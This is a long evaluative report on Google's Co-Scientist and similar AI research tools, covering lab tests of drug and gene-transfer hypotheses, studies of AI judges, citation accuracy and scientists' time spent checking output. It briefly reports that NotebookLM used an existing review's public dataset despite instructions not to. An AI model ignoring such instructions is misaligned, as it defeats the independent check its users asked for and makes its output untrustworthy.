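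The study covers one narrow topic in meteorology, and one of the two experts was the lead author of the original review. Al Kalbani and colleagues cite two other tests of language models on papers. In one, GPT-4 Turbo answered eight specific questions with 86% to 98% accuracy, and in the other, three models ranged from 20% to 88%. Accuracy seems to depend heavily on the question and the papers, so a group would learn more from checking 20 cells of its own table than from any published average.

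Al Kalbani and colleagues had also planned to include NotebookLM in their search test, but they had to leave its results out because it used the public dataset from the original review despite their instructions not to. This problem makes such tools hard to test on published work. It could also affect anyone who wants an independent check of an existing review, because a search tool with web access may find the review's own list of papers and return it.

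They advise treating an AI-written synthesis as a list of claims to verify rather than a draft. For the barley group, this would mean using the Literature Insights report to decide which passages to read, then writing its own account of what the five papers found.

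## Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's hypotheses

The laboratory evidence on Co-Scientist comes mainly from three problems on which Google and its academic partners tried the 2025 version: finding drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, finding drugs for liver scarring, and explaining how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. According to Gottweis and Natarajan, all three cases involved "expert-in-the-loop guidance", so the results depend on the specialists' judgement as well as the system's output.

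Researchers ran the leukaemia and liver scarring experiments after Co-Scientist had made its proposals. The bacterial experiments had already been done, and researchers tested whether the system could reach the result without having seen it.

### Leukaemia drugs

Google's researchers used Co-Scientist to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing cancer of the blood and bone marrow. Drugs already approved for other diseases have an advantage because doctors know their usual doses and side effects. The system wrote up its candidates in the style of grant proposals to the US National Institutes of Health, and oncologists reviewed them and chose which to test, according to the slides in Google Cloud's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs* (2026).

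The experts picked five of the 30 proposals that ranked highest in the idea tournament. Three of the five drugs killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory.

Gottweis and Natarajan report that the suggested drugs worked in several cell lines "at clinically relevant concentrations". A cell line is a population of cells, usually from one patient, that keeps dividing in the laboratory. Researchers expose the cells to increasing amounts of a drug and measure how many survive at each dose. The concentration matters because almost any substance kills cells at a high enough dose. A clinically relevant concentration is one that the drug could realistically reach in a patient's blood. A drug that works at a low dose is also less likely to affect other parts of the body.

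Three successes out of five is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate of drugs chosen this way runs from about 15% to 95%. Google's post and slides also don't describe a control group, such as five cancer drugs picked at random or five that oncologists chose without AI. Many toxic compounds kill leukaemia cells in a dish, so some control drugs would probably have worked too.

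How the other 25 proposals would have performed is also unknown. If the oncologists picked the five most promising, the success rate for the whole list is probably lower than 60%. If they favoured surprising ideas over safe ones, it could be higher. Because the oncologists chose which ideas to test, the result applies to them and the system together, and a user who tests the top five ideas without a specialist's advice can't expect the same success. Google can fairly reply that it built Co-Scientist for experts and expects them to choose from a ranked list.

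It is also unclear how new the ideas were. Gottweis and Natarajan show results for only one drug, KIRA6, which reduced the survival of the KG-1 cell line. They describe it as one of three "novel" predictions, but don't say whether those are the three drugs that succeeded in the test of five. Google Cloud calls the leukaemia candidates "existing approved drugs" in its slides, but KIRA6 is an unapproved research compound, so it lacks the main advantage of repurposing. It has no established human dose, so its "clinically relevant" concentration can only be an estimate.

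A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may still fail as a treatment in patients. The liver may break the drug down before it reaches the bone marrow, or proteins in the blood may bind most of it. The drug may also kill the healthy cells that make new blood, and leukaemia cells that survive the first dose can become resistant. Sensible next steps would be to test the same doses on healthy blood-forming cells and on fresh samples from patients, and then to test the drug in animals. Google's post and slides report none of these tests.

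### Liver scarring

The liver study is more informative because it includes failures and a comparison with a scientist's own ideas. Liver fibrosis is the build-up of scar tissue after long-term damage, such as from viral infection or alcohol. According to Guan and colleagues, it kills about a million people a year, and doctors have few options unless they can treat the underlying cause.

The team tested drugs on organoids, tiny pieces of lab-grown tissue that reproduce some of the structure of an organ. The experiment had four main steps:

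1. The researchers modified human stem cells so that any cell producing a certain type of collagen, a major component of scar tissue, would also glow.
2. They turned the stem cells into liver precursor cells and put 10,000 of them in each small well.
3. Three days later, they added TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers scarring. Some of the wells received a drug at the same time.
4. Over the following days, they measured the glow to track scarring and counted cell nuclei to see whether the drug was poisoning the tissue.

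Researchers picked the disease, built the organoids and asked Co-Scientist only about epigenomic changes. It suggested blocking three kinds of protein involved in these changes, called HDACs, BRD4 and DNMT1. The paper's abstract says Co-Scientist recommended vorinostat, an approved cancer drug that blocks HDACs, but the main text describes its suggestions only as kinds of protein to block.

For comparison, Gary Peltz of Stanford, a co-author, chose two other epigenomic targets from the literature. The team also included three types of drug that had worked in its earlier organoid experiments. The last column of the table shows how much each drug reduced the changes that TGFβ causes in chromatin, the package of DNA and proteins inside the cell nucleus.

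| What the drug blocks | Who or what suggested it | Effect on scarring | Reduction in chromatin changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDACs (vorinostat) | Co-Scientist | Reduced | 91% |
| BRD4 (three drugs) | Co-Scientist | Reduced by all three | 43% |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | Not reduced; toxic to the cells | Not given |
| EZH2 | Peltz | Not reduced | Not given |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | Not reduced | Not given |
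| TGFβ receptor | Earlier experiments | Reduced | 100% |
| p38 | Earlier experiments | Reduced | 94% |
| GSK3β | Earlier experiments | Reduced | 84% |

Vorinostat and the BRD4 drugs reduced scarring at doses that didn't harm the organoids. In stained samples, the treated organoids also had more of the liver's working cells than untreated scarred organoids. The researchers concluded that the drugs promote regeneration as well as limit scarring.

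TGFβ had changed the chromatin around 636 genes, and vorinostat reduced the number of these changes, not the amount of scar tissue, by 91%. The team measured this with a technique that Co-Scientist had recommended. The BRD4 drugs prevented less than half of the changes but still blocked scarring, so the chromatin figure is a poor measure of how well a drug works.

Guan and colleagues also conclude that epigenomic changes are an important cause of fibrosis, because all five successful types of drug reduced them. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the drugs work. The p38 drug blocks a signalling pathway, not an epigenomic protein, yet it prevented 94% of the changes. Scarring may therefore cause some of the changes, in which case any drug that prevents scarring would also prevent them. A drug suggested by Co-Scientist can work even if the system's explanation is wrong or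 incomplete.

Two of Co-Scientist's three targets worked and neither of Peltz's did, but the comparison is too small to show that the system is better than a scientist. If two of the five targets were always going to work and chance alone decided who suggested which, both would still be on Co-Scientist's list 30% of the time. Peltz was also only one scientist, and another specialist might have chosen differently. Including his targets was still a good idea, and other groups could do something similar. Before running Hypothesis Generation, a laboratory could write down its own best ideas, then test a few from each list without telling the person who measures the results which list each idea came from.

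In earlier experiments, vorinostat had reduced liver scarring in rodents and suppressed the activation of the liver cells that can turn into scar-producing cells. Guan and colleagues cite these experiments, but write that nobody had considered the drug as a treatment for liver fibrosis. A specialist searching for studies of vorinostat and the liver could have found them. In the system's defence, successful repurposing often depends on noticing evidence that others have neglected. Earlier evidence also doesn't guarantee success. Drugs that block EZH2 had reduced liver fibrosis in two mouse models, which was one of Peltz's reasons for choosing this target, but the drug he tested had no effect in the organoids.

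The EZH2 drug's failure could mean that mice or the organoids are a poor guide to human livers. The organoids contain no immune cells, which play an important part in many liver diseases. A drug that works through the immune system would look useless in this test, and one that causes harmful inflammation might look safe.

Another limitation is that the team added each drug together with TGFβ, so the experiment tested only whether the drug could prevent scars from forming. Most patients already have years of scarring by the time they need treatment. Gottweis and Natarajan suggested in 2025 that some of the candidates might reverse signs of disease, but testing this would require letting scars develop before adding the drug.

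Vorinostat's approval for cancer makes a clinical trial easier to start, and Guan and colleagues note that it hasn't caused obvious liver injury in patients. But people with cancer may accept side effects that would be unacceptable in a drug for slowly progressing liver disease, which patients might have to take for years. BRD4 drugs are still in clinical trials. Guan and colleagues also warn that many drugs for fibrosis have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients.

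Google's early account of the study was more favourable than the final paper. In a chart caption from February 2025, Gottweis and Natarajan wrote that all the treatments Co-Scientist suggested showed promising activity. The September paper reports that the DNMT1 drug failed and was too toxic to develop further. The chart may have left this drug out. The paper's figure of two out of three is the better success rate to quote.

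Twelve of the paper's 21 authors work for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Seven other people are credited with producing the experimental data, though several of the Alphabet employees helped analyse it. A repeat of the study by a group without ties to Google would be valuable.

### Gene transfer between bacteria

Penadés and Costa's group at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), genetic elements that can build a virus-like shell but not a tail. A given phage tail fits only some bacteria, so it was puzzling that the same elements appear in several species. They exploit the viruses that infect their bacterial hosts, and in Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, Penadés calls them "a parasite of a parasite". Transfer of these elements between species can also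 spread genes for antibiotic resistance.

*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* points out that validating an AI system's hypothesis can take decades. The group avoided the wait by comparing Co-Scientist's hypotheses with a result it hadn't yet published, which couldn't have been in the system's training data or on the web. Co-Scientist's top-ranked idea, that the shells take tails from different phages, matched this result.

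Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) quotes Costa as telling the BBC that the main hypothesis was "a mirror" of results that had taken his team several years. News reports compared Co-Scientist's speed with the team's, as in Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days*. The comparison is unfair to the scientists, who, according to the same Live Science article, first suspected that the elements took tails from other phages, then proved it with experiments. Co-Scientist produced only the hypothesis, so its two days should be compared with the time the team needed to come up with the idea, not the years it spent on the whole project.

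A more serious criticism is that the material the Imperial group gave Co-Scientist included a large clue, the group's own 2023 paper on how these elements take tails from phages. At the time, the researchers thought an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that the shells can also pick up tails floating outside cells, which explains how the elements reach new species.

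So the most important premise of the secret result was already public. The remaining step was to realise that tails from a wider range of phages would let the elements enter a wider range of bacteria. Penadés accepts that all the pieces were already in print, but credits the system with putting them together.

This ability is still useful. The Imperial group knew the literature as well as anyone, but had assumed a limit that turned out not to exist. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked that supposed limit, in which case it would sometimes also propose things that are impossible. One question can't show how often this would happen. A better test would use several unpublished results, including some in which the apparent limit is real, and count the wrong answers as well as the right ones.

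The scientists could also recognise the right answer immediately, whereas another laboratory would have had to test several plausible ideas.

Gottweis and Natarajan call the result an "in silico discovery" (one made by computer), but in the caption of their timeline they call it a "re-discovery", which is more accurate. The system's hypothesis that the elements might also spread by conjugation could become stronger evidence, because nobody knew the answer when it was generated.

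This result is further from a treatment than those of either drug study, because it explains a process without providing a way to stop it. Costa hopes scientists can learn to engineer the elements to combat antimicrobial resistance.

### ALS and FutureHouse's Robin

Researchers at MIT and Harvard have also worked with Co-Scientist on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Google DeepMind gives no experimental results for ALS in its launch announcement, so this work provides little evidence so far about the quality of the system's hypotheses. To be as useful as the liver study, a report on the ALS work would need to include how many proposals the researchers tested, who chose them and how many failed.

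On the same day as Google's article, *Nature* published a paper on Robin, a similar system from FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco. In a press release on the two papers, Nature Asia says both systems help with several stages of research, such as generating hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data. Their developers intend them to assist researchers, not replace them.

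FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Robin proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, and people tested it on cells in the laboratory. Robin analysed the data and suggested follow-up experiments. In Google's liver study, Co-Scientist suggested which measurements to make, but the human authors analysed the results. The two systems worked on different diseases with different experiments, so their results don't show which produces better hypotheses.

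### From hypotheses to experiments and manuscripts

Google extended Co-Scientist in a similar direction three months later. Samuel Schmidgall, Tao Tu and colleagues posted *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* on 27 August 2026. The paper describes a "specialized configuration" of the system that can also run experiments and write papers, and it reports results in materials science, biology and computing.

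In a materials science test, Co-Scientist had to find a safe set of starting chemicals for making MXenes, a family of very thin, layered materials that contain metal and carbon or nitrogen. The partly automated reactor connected to it passes hot gases over a surface, where they react and leave a thin layer. The reactor produced a layered material that shares key structural features with a known MXene. The researchers write that they need further experiments to confirm how its atoms are arranged, so it is not yet clear that the system found a new way to make MXenes.

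The other materials result is more complete. Using Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reasoning model, Co-Scientist took minutes to adapt recipes for three semiconductors to a particular laboratory's equipment and constraints. The researchers then grew single layers of all three (molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide) without repeated attempts. Scientists already knew how to grow these materials, so the result is evidence that the system can adapt a method, not that it can invent one. The system could still save a laboratory weeks of trial and error. Estimating the time saved would require knowing how often an experienced researcher succeeds on the first attempt with the same equipment.

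The biology test concerned *E. coli* bacteria engineered to change how they swarm, or move together across a surface, in response to a chemical called IPTG. Co-Scientist used a few images to predict the shape of the swarms at different IPTG concentrations. Its predictions matched measurements the researchers had made but not published.

Like the Imperial test, this test compared the system's answer with a result that people already had. But a numerical prediction is harder to get right by luck than a general explanation, and it leaves less room for generous interpretation. How hard the prediction was depends on how close the concentrations in the images were to those in the predictions, because estimating a value between two known points is much easier than predicting one well outside the known range.

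In computing, Co-Scientist designed a new way of organising a language model's work while it answers a question. The resulting system scored higher than six leading models on two versions of HealthBench, a test of how well AI answers questions about health. Doctors who did not know which system had written each answer judged that the new design reduced potential harm to patients. The abstract does not give the size of this reduction or the number of doctors. A fair comparison would let each of the six models use as much computing power per question as the new system, since extra computation alone can improve answers.

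The team also assessed complete research papers written by Co-Scientist. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews. The reviews showed that the system's reliability modules, which are meant to catch problems in its manuscripts, reduced hallucinations and plagiarism and made the proposed research safer.

The study's abstract gives no figure for how often the papers still contained invented methods. This matters because an invented method is harder to spot than an invented reference. A reader can search for a reference, but a sentence such as "we repeated each measurement three times" may look normal even if it is false. A laboratory that uses AI to draft a methods section should check every step against its own records.

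*No. 023* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, compares these results with Terminal-Bench Science, a benchmark released the same week. The benchmark contains 70 tasks that researchers took from their own work in five fields. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, passed about 30% of them, though newer models may do better. Torres concludes that AI can handle some narrow, well-defined problems on its own but is still far from general scientific competence. Schmidgall and colleagues chose the problems on which they report success, whereas the benchmark's tasks came from many researchers.

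Google is also developing agents that run experiments with a robot. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来* ("design, experiments and error correction, all on its own"; 张, 2026) describes a system that designs molecules, tests them with a liquid-handling robot and uses the results to plan the next round. The article doesn't identify the system as part of Co-Scientist.

A framework called VERID keeps a digital copy of the laboratory bench, which records the position of the robot's arm, the volume of liquid in each well and the number of pipette tips left. Before sending a command to the robot, it checks for problems such as a collision or a container of the wrong type. It also saves video and a log of the robot's actions so researchers can trace what happened.

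In one experiment, the system screened molecules against myoglobin, a protein found in muscle, and seemed to have found a better one. Controls then showed that the molecule didn't really recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Without the controls, it would have kept trying to improve a molecule that didn't work, and wasted more resources with each round. Google describes the system as a research prototype, and scientists still have to review its designs and protocols and supervise the robot.

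Hypothesis Generation doesn't appear to have any of these abilities. Google DeepMind introduced it as a tool for developing hypotheses, and Google hasn't announced a version that can control laboratory equipment or write complete papers. But the Gemini for Science product page lists "lab collaboration" as one of the foundations of the new shared workbench for the Labs experiments. This might eventually mean a connection to instruments, or it could equally mean that colleagues can work on a project together.

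Users can still apply the feedback loop from the newer work by adding each test result, including any failure, to their research goal and starting another run. This is slower than connecting the system to a reactor, but it lets researchers check the controls before a false result affects the next hypotheses.

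## How good AI-generated hypotheses and citations are

The laboratory tests of Co-Scientist covered a handful of problems that Google and its partners had chosen. Other researchers have since evaluated AI-generated hypotheses and citations on a much larger scale. They tested other systems, so their results apply to Hypothesis Generation only as far as it works similarly.

### Scientists' ratings of AI ideas

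Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked scientists to judge AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from their own papers. They tested 26 general-purpose language models from eight providers, including Google, but not Co-Scientist. The study had four steps:

1. The team collected 121,640 preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences.
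2. A language model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. The team discarded any puzzle or background text that came too close to the authors' answer.
3. Each of the 26 models received only the puzzle and the background, and proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.
4. The authors received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. They rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue it.

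In all, 6,749 scientists took part. After removing careless responses, the team kept 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 of them.

The scientists who rated the hypotheses had just written papers on the same puzzles, so few people were better placed to judge them. But they knew that AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings. The ratings are also opinions, because nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory.

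Scientists' willingness to pursue an idea depended mainly on how likely they thought it was to be true. Each extra point for probability went with 0.31 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, although they rated these as less novel. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's ideas, even though they didn't rate them as less novel, feasible or probable.

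Ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability were all lowest in the social sciences, though the differences between fields were small. Bao and colleagues suggest this may be because social scientists disagree more about basic theories, which leaves a model with no standard view to build on.

### Missing null hypotheses and similar ideas

A null hypothesis states that an effect or difference doesn't exist. Bao and colleagues counted only substantive nulls, in which the researcher expects no effect, even though others might expect one. In the invented barley example, a substantive null would be that a dry spell kills the same amount of pollen in variety A as in variety B.

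Scientists proposed null hypotheses in only 0.8% of the papers, and every model proposed them even less often. When scientists had proposed one, none of the models did so in 90.6% of cases. Giving the models the paper's introduction or letting an agent search the web didn't close the gap.

The most likely cause is that journals publish fewer studies that found no effect, so models have fewer examples to learn from. Training models to please users could be another cause, but models without this training didn't consistently propose more null hypotheses.

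This affects how researchers can use the ideas in a report more than how many ideas it contains. Even at the human rate of 0.8%, most reports would probably not include a null hypothesis. But a laboratory with a long list of untested ideas can benefit greatly from a null hypothesis that would rule out several of them at once, as equal pollen survival would in the barley example.

The results on similarity were more favourable. Models that answer immediately tended to propose much the same hypotheses as one another, but reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, produced a wider range. Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between the reasoning models' hypotheses and those of the human authors. They measured diversity using software that compares the meaning of texts. This method can show that two hypotheses concern different things, but not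 that they involve different mechanisms.

### How well AI judges agree with experts

The team also tested AI judges by asking three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scale as the scientists. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any question, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The models put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists gave weak ideas low scores. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

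The team then converted the scientists' ratings into pairwise comparisons to see how often a judge picked the idea the scientist had preferred. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Judge | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring each idea separately | 36% | 43% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing the two directly | 58% | 60% | 53% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, scoring separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
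| OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, comparing directly | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| A model trained on the scientists' ratings (biology only) | 62% | 67% | 69% |

The separate scores probably fall below 50% because the judges often gave both ideas the same score. Direct comparison, the method Co-Scientist's Ranking agent uses, worked better, but the judges' preferences sometimes changed when the team reworded the question without changing its meaning.

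Experts also disagree with each other, so an accuracy of 60% is not as poor as it looks. In a separate analysis of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair 61% of the time. Reviewing finished papers is a different task from rating hypotheses, so this figure is only a rough guide to how well any judge could do. The trained model in the last row did better than the reviewers, and the team has released it. Its success shows that a judge can learn what scientists currently like, but not that it can learn which ideas are true.

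These judges date from 2025, and newer models seem to agree with experts more closely. *InsightPro* (November 2026), a paper on another system for generating research ideas, had three experts score 72 ideas from 12 fields without knowing which system had produced them. Scores from GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. Stronger judges also agreed with the experts more closely. The exception was soundness, on which every judge agreed with the experts least. Soundness is probably the quality that matters most to someone about to spend six months on an experiment.

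Other results depend heavily on the sample and the question:

- *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) tested judges on ideas in language processing, a field of computer science. The best was right 53.3% of the time, against 56.1% consistency among human reviewers. Ideas that a person had picked from the AI's list tended to score higher than the AI's own top choices.
- In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), AI judges agreed well with six experts about the originality of 22 mathematical ideas. The experts agreed poorly even with one another about feasibility.
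- *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reports a novelty judge that agreed with experts about as well as its estimate for human raters, on 98 language-processing proposals. But the margin of error was wide, and the researchers had used the same proposals to choose the judge's settings.

None of the three tested Co-Scientist. Together with the newer result, they suggest that AI judges have become useful for an initial sort of ideas, especially by novelty. They give less reason to trust an AI judge on whether an idea will work.

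### What applies to a tournament of agents

Bao and colleagues point out that they tested a single round of answers, whereas Co-Scientist lets a scientist work with it over repeated rounds. Some of their findings should still apply to that kind of use.

The shortage of null hypotheses is the weakness most likely to carry over to Co-Scientist. Searching the web didn't solve the problem for other agents, and Google doesn't describe any of Co-Scientist's agents as looking for cases where an effect might be absent. The Reflection agent can criticise a hypothesis, but this doesn't produce the opposite one. Users can partly make up for this by writing the null into their research goal. The barley group could ask for "the strongest case that pollen survival does not differ between the varieties", then compare the result with the highest-ranked idea.

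Similarity between ideas may be less of a problem than it was in 2025 if Hypothesis Generation now runs on a reasoning model. The study is not conclusive on this because its models worked independently, whereas Co-Scientist's agents build on the winning ideas from earlier rounds, which could narrow the range of ideas again.

The judges' tendency to avoid low scores should hardly affect the tournament, because one idea has to lose each match. But it could make the earlier review, in which Reflection screens hypotheses, too lenient and let more weak ideas into the tournament.

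A tournament can also correct some of a judge's mistakes by holding many matches. If a judge picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pick the better one in a best-of-nine series about 73% of the time. But the errors often aren't independent. A model that picks an idea for a bad reason in the first match will probably pick it for the same reason in the ninth. More matches then make the ranking more stable but not more accurate.

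Two of the judges also rated the AI's hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the AI's ideas an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' ideas 4.36. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses in the study, so these scores can't be compared with expert ratings. If the Ranking agent has a similar preference for AI-generated ideas, it could undervalue a user's own idea. Such a preference could also have helped Co-Scientist in Google's 2025 evaluation, where its ideas overtook the experts' guesses in a ranking by its own judge.

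### Working links and supported claims

A citation can be wrong because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or doesn't support the claim. Clicking the link reliably reveals only the first problem.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked whether web links cited by ten models and research agents from 2025 worked. Co-Scientist was not among them. If a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. They classified failed links with no archived copy as invented, although a few of these pages may have existed because the archive is incomplete.

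By this measure, the systems invented between 3% and 13% of their links. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate at 13.3%, and another 5.2% of its links led to pages that had since disappeared. The same model with ordinary web search invented 4.8%. OpenAI's research agent invented 3.5%, so a long report doesn't have to contain many invented links.

Dead links were easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks whether a page exists, and let them correct their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of dead links fell from 6.1% to 0.1%, and GPT-5.1's from 16.0% to 0.6%. Turner (2026) observes in *Agent Skill* that models invent references much less often than they used to. A person or a model can still easily overstate what a real paper shows when citing it.

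Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), from the consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured this second problem in *Cited but Not Verified*. They used 14 models with web search to write cited reports on 130 research questions. An AI judge then compared each claim with the page cited for it. They tested two Gemini models, but not Co-Scientist.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
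|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |

The last column is probably too harsh. If a report had one citation at the end of a passage, that source had to support every uncited sentence before it. The judge also failed uncertain cases. An unsupported claim may still be true, with better evidence elsewhere. Even so, the gap between the first and last columns is too large to ignore, and a reader who only checked that the links worked would have missed nearly all the problems.

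More searching made the citations worse. When the team raised the number of times a model could use its tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links remained valid and relevant. The researchers think the models mixed up facts when they had to combine too many sources. Co-Scientist's separate agents for writing and reviewing may protect it from this, but the extra work in an Advanced Run doesn't necessarily make its citations more reliable than those in a Standard Run.

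Dividing the work among agents doesn't automatically prevent such errors. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces unsupported claims through three open-source research systems, again excluding Co-Scientist. Most agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem arose when the coordinating agent added citations to the final report. If Co-Scientist has the same weakness, the errors would enter when Meta-review writes up the results, after Reflection has reviewed the individual hypotheses.

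### The accuracy of Kosmos reports

Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, is more like Co-Scientist than an ordinary research agent is. Given a research objective and a dataset, it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system reads about 1,500 papers in an average run. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code behind an analysis.

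The team gave 102 statements from three Kosmos reports to scientists with relevant expertise. Without seeing the sources Kosmos had used, the scientists had to find support for each statement in the literature or reproduce the result. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate.

| Type of statement | Accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% |
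| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

The third row, on interpretations, is the most relevant to Hypothesis Generation because, like an interpretation, a hypothesis goes beyond what any one source shows. Its accuracy rate is also the least certain, because the percentages imply a sample of only 19 interpretations, 11 of them accurate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The second row, on statements from the literature, is a better guide to how accurate a hypothesis's premises are. At that rate, a report with 40 such statements would contain about seven errors.

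Edison Scientific's own researchers wrote much of the paper and selected the three reports, which they call representative. The evaluation is still stronger than an AI judge's score because the scientists looked for the evidence independently. Unlike the citation test, however, it doesn't measure whether Kosmos cited the right paper, so a true statement could pass with the wrong citation.

Seven research groups that worked with Edison estimated that the findings of a long run would have taken them about six months on average. Edison itself calculated about four months, based on the papers read and the analyses completed. Both figures measure the work done in a run. To estimate the time saved, a laboratory would have to subtract the time it takes to find the fifth of the statements that are false.

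### Google's Citation Checker

A citation can link to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Citation Checker, which Google DeepMind added to Antigravity on 1 December 2026, checks whether cited papers support the claims about them, according to Abdullahi. It is part of a plugin called Scientific Literature, which also includes Dataset Curator and an improved tool for finding papers. Google DeepMind estimates that with Dataset Curator, work that used to take weeks can now take hours.

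Mazumdar and colleagues announced Citation Checker as a tool for Antigravity, so a Hypothesis Generation user would have to take the report to Antigravity to check its citations.

A research group can test the checker on claims from its own field before relying on it. The group could take 20 claims from papers it knows well and alter ten of them slightly, for example by changing "reduced" to "prevented" or "wheat" to "barley". It could then count how many altered claims the checker misses and how many correct claims it flags, since false flags waste researchers' time. The set should include claims from a few paywalled papers.

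If Citation Checker runs on Gemini, it may also miss what Co-Scientist misses. Turner has written a different tool, also called Citation Checker, that produces a ranked list of possible problems and suggested corrections. He built it partly to catch his own mistakes, such as when he cited a 2009 paper by two authors but meant their 2007 paper.

Neither tool removes the user's duty to search for contrary evidence that the report left out.

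### Hours saved and hours spent checking

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), the September study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, has the effort of checking as one of its main subjects. It draws on the survey of 637 scientists mentioned earlier, about 15 million anonymised interactions with Gemini, and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, but includes no tests of Hypothesis Generation.

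The scientists reported saving about seven hours a week, which they mostly put back into research. Nearly half used AI every day. They used general-purpose models such as Gemini for analysis, programming and manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions within a particular field.

The gains came with new delays. About 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the previous two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall quotes Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, on the time spent checking AI output. Of the scientists who saved time with AI, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

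A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist may need to run an experiment to test a hypothesis. According to Gamble, scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on validation.

Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog. A growing backlog might therefore mean that scientists have more good ideas, or that they have more plausible ones that they can't easily dismiss. Codreanu suspects that many of the hypotheses are worth considering, and is optimistic that AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and expected value.

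Fifteen of the study's 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, including all three who led it, and the usage data come from Google's own products. The estimate of hours saved deserves the most caution, because it favours Google and relies on people's own estimates. Hall also notes that the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The findings on backlogs and checking are less convenient for a company that sells AI, so Google's involvement is less of a reason to doubt them.

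Evidence on other literature tools is similar. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, an online collection of research on academic search, such tools can reduce the initial work of searching and screening. But they may find fewer of the relevant papers, and writing prompts and checking results can take as much time as the tools save.

### The case for wider use and the calls for guard rails

The survey by Codreanu and colleagues provides a reasonable case for using these tools more widely. Most of the scientists said that AI, besides saving time, gave them better access to insights from other disciplines and made research more ambitious. An idea from a neighbouring field may be very useful even if the rest of the report is mediocre. Bao and colleagues, who are among the more critical researchers, accept that AI's occasional strong proposals can add value.

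But about half of the scientists in Google's survey said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. This fits the finding that scientists prefer AI ideas that seem familiar and likely to be true. If a tool rarely proposes that an effect is absent and its users choose the safest proposals, both push research toward safer projects.

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in the abstracts of about 39 million papers in medicine and the social sciences. The share of papers that reported no null result or expectation had been falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but rose afterwards, more sharply in medicine. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that AI was the cause. For instance, researchers may have turned to large datasets, where null results are rarer because even small effects can be detected. The team also tested whether AI removes null statements when it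 polishes a text, and found that polishing didn't change their frequency.

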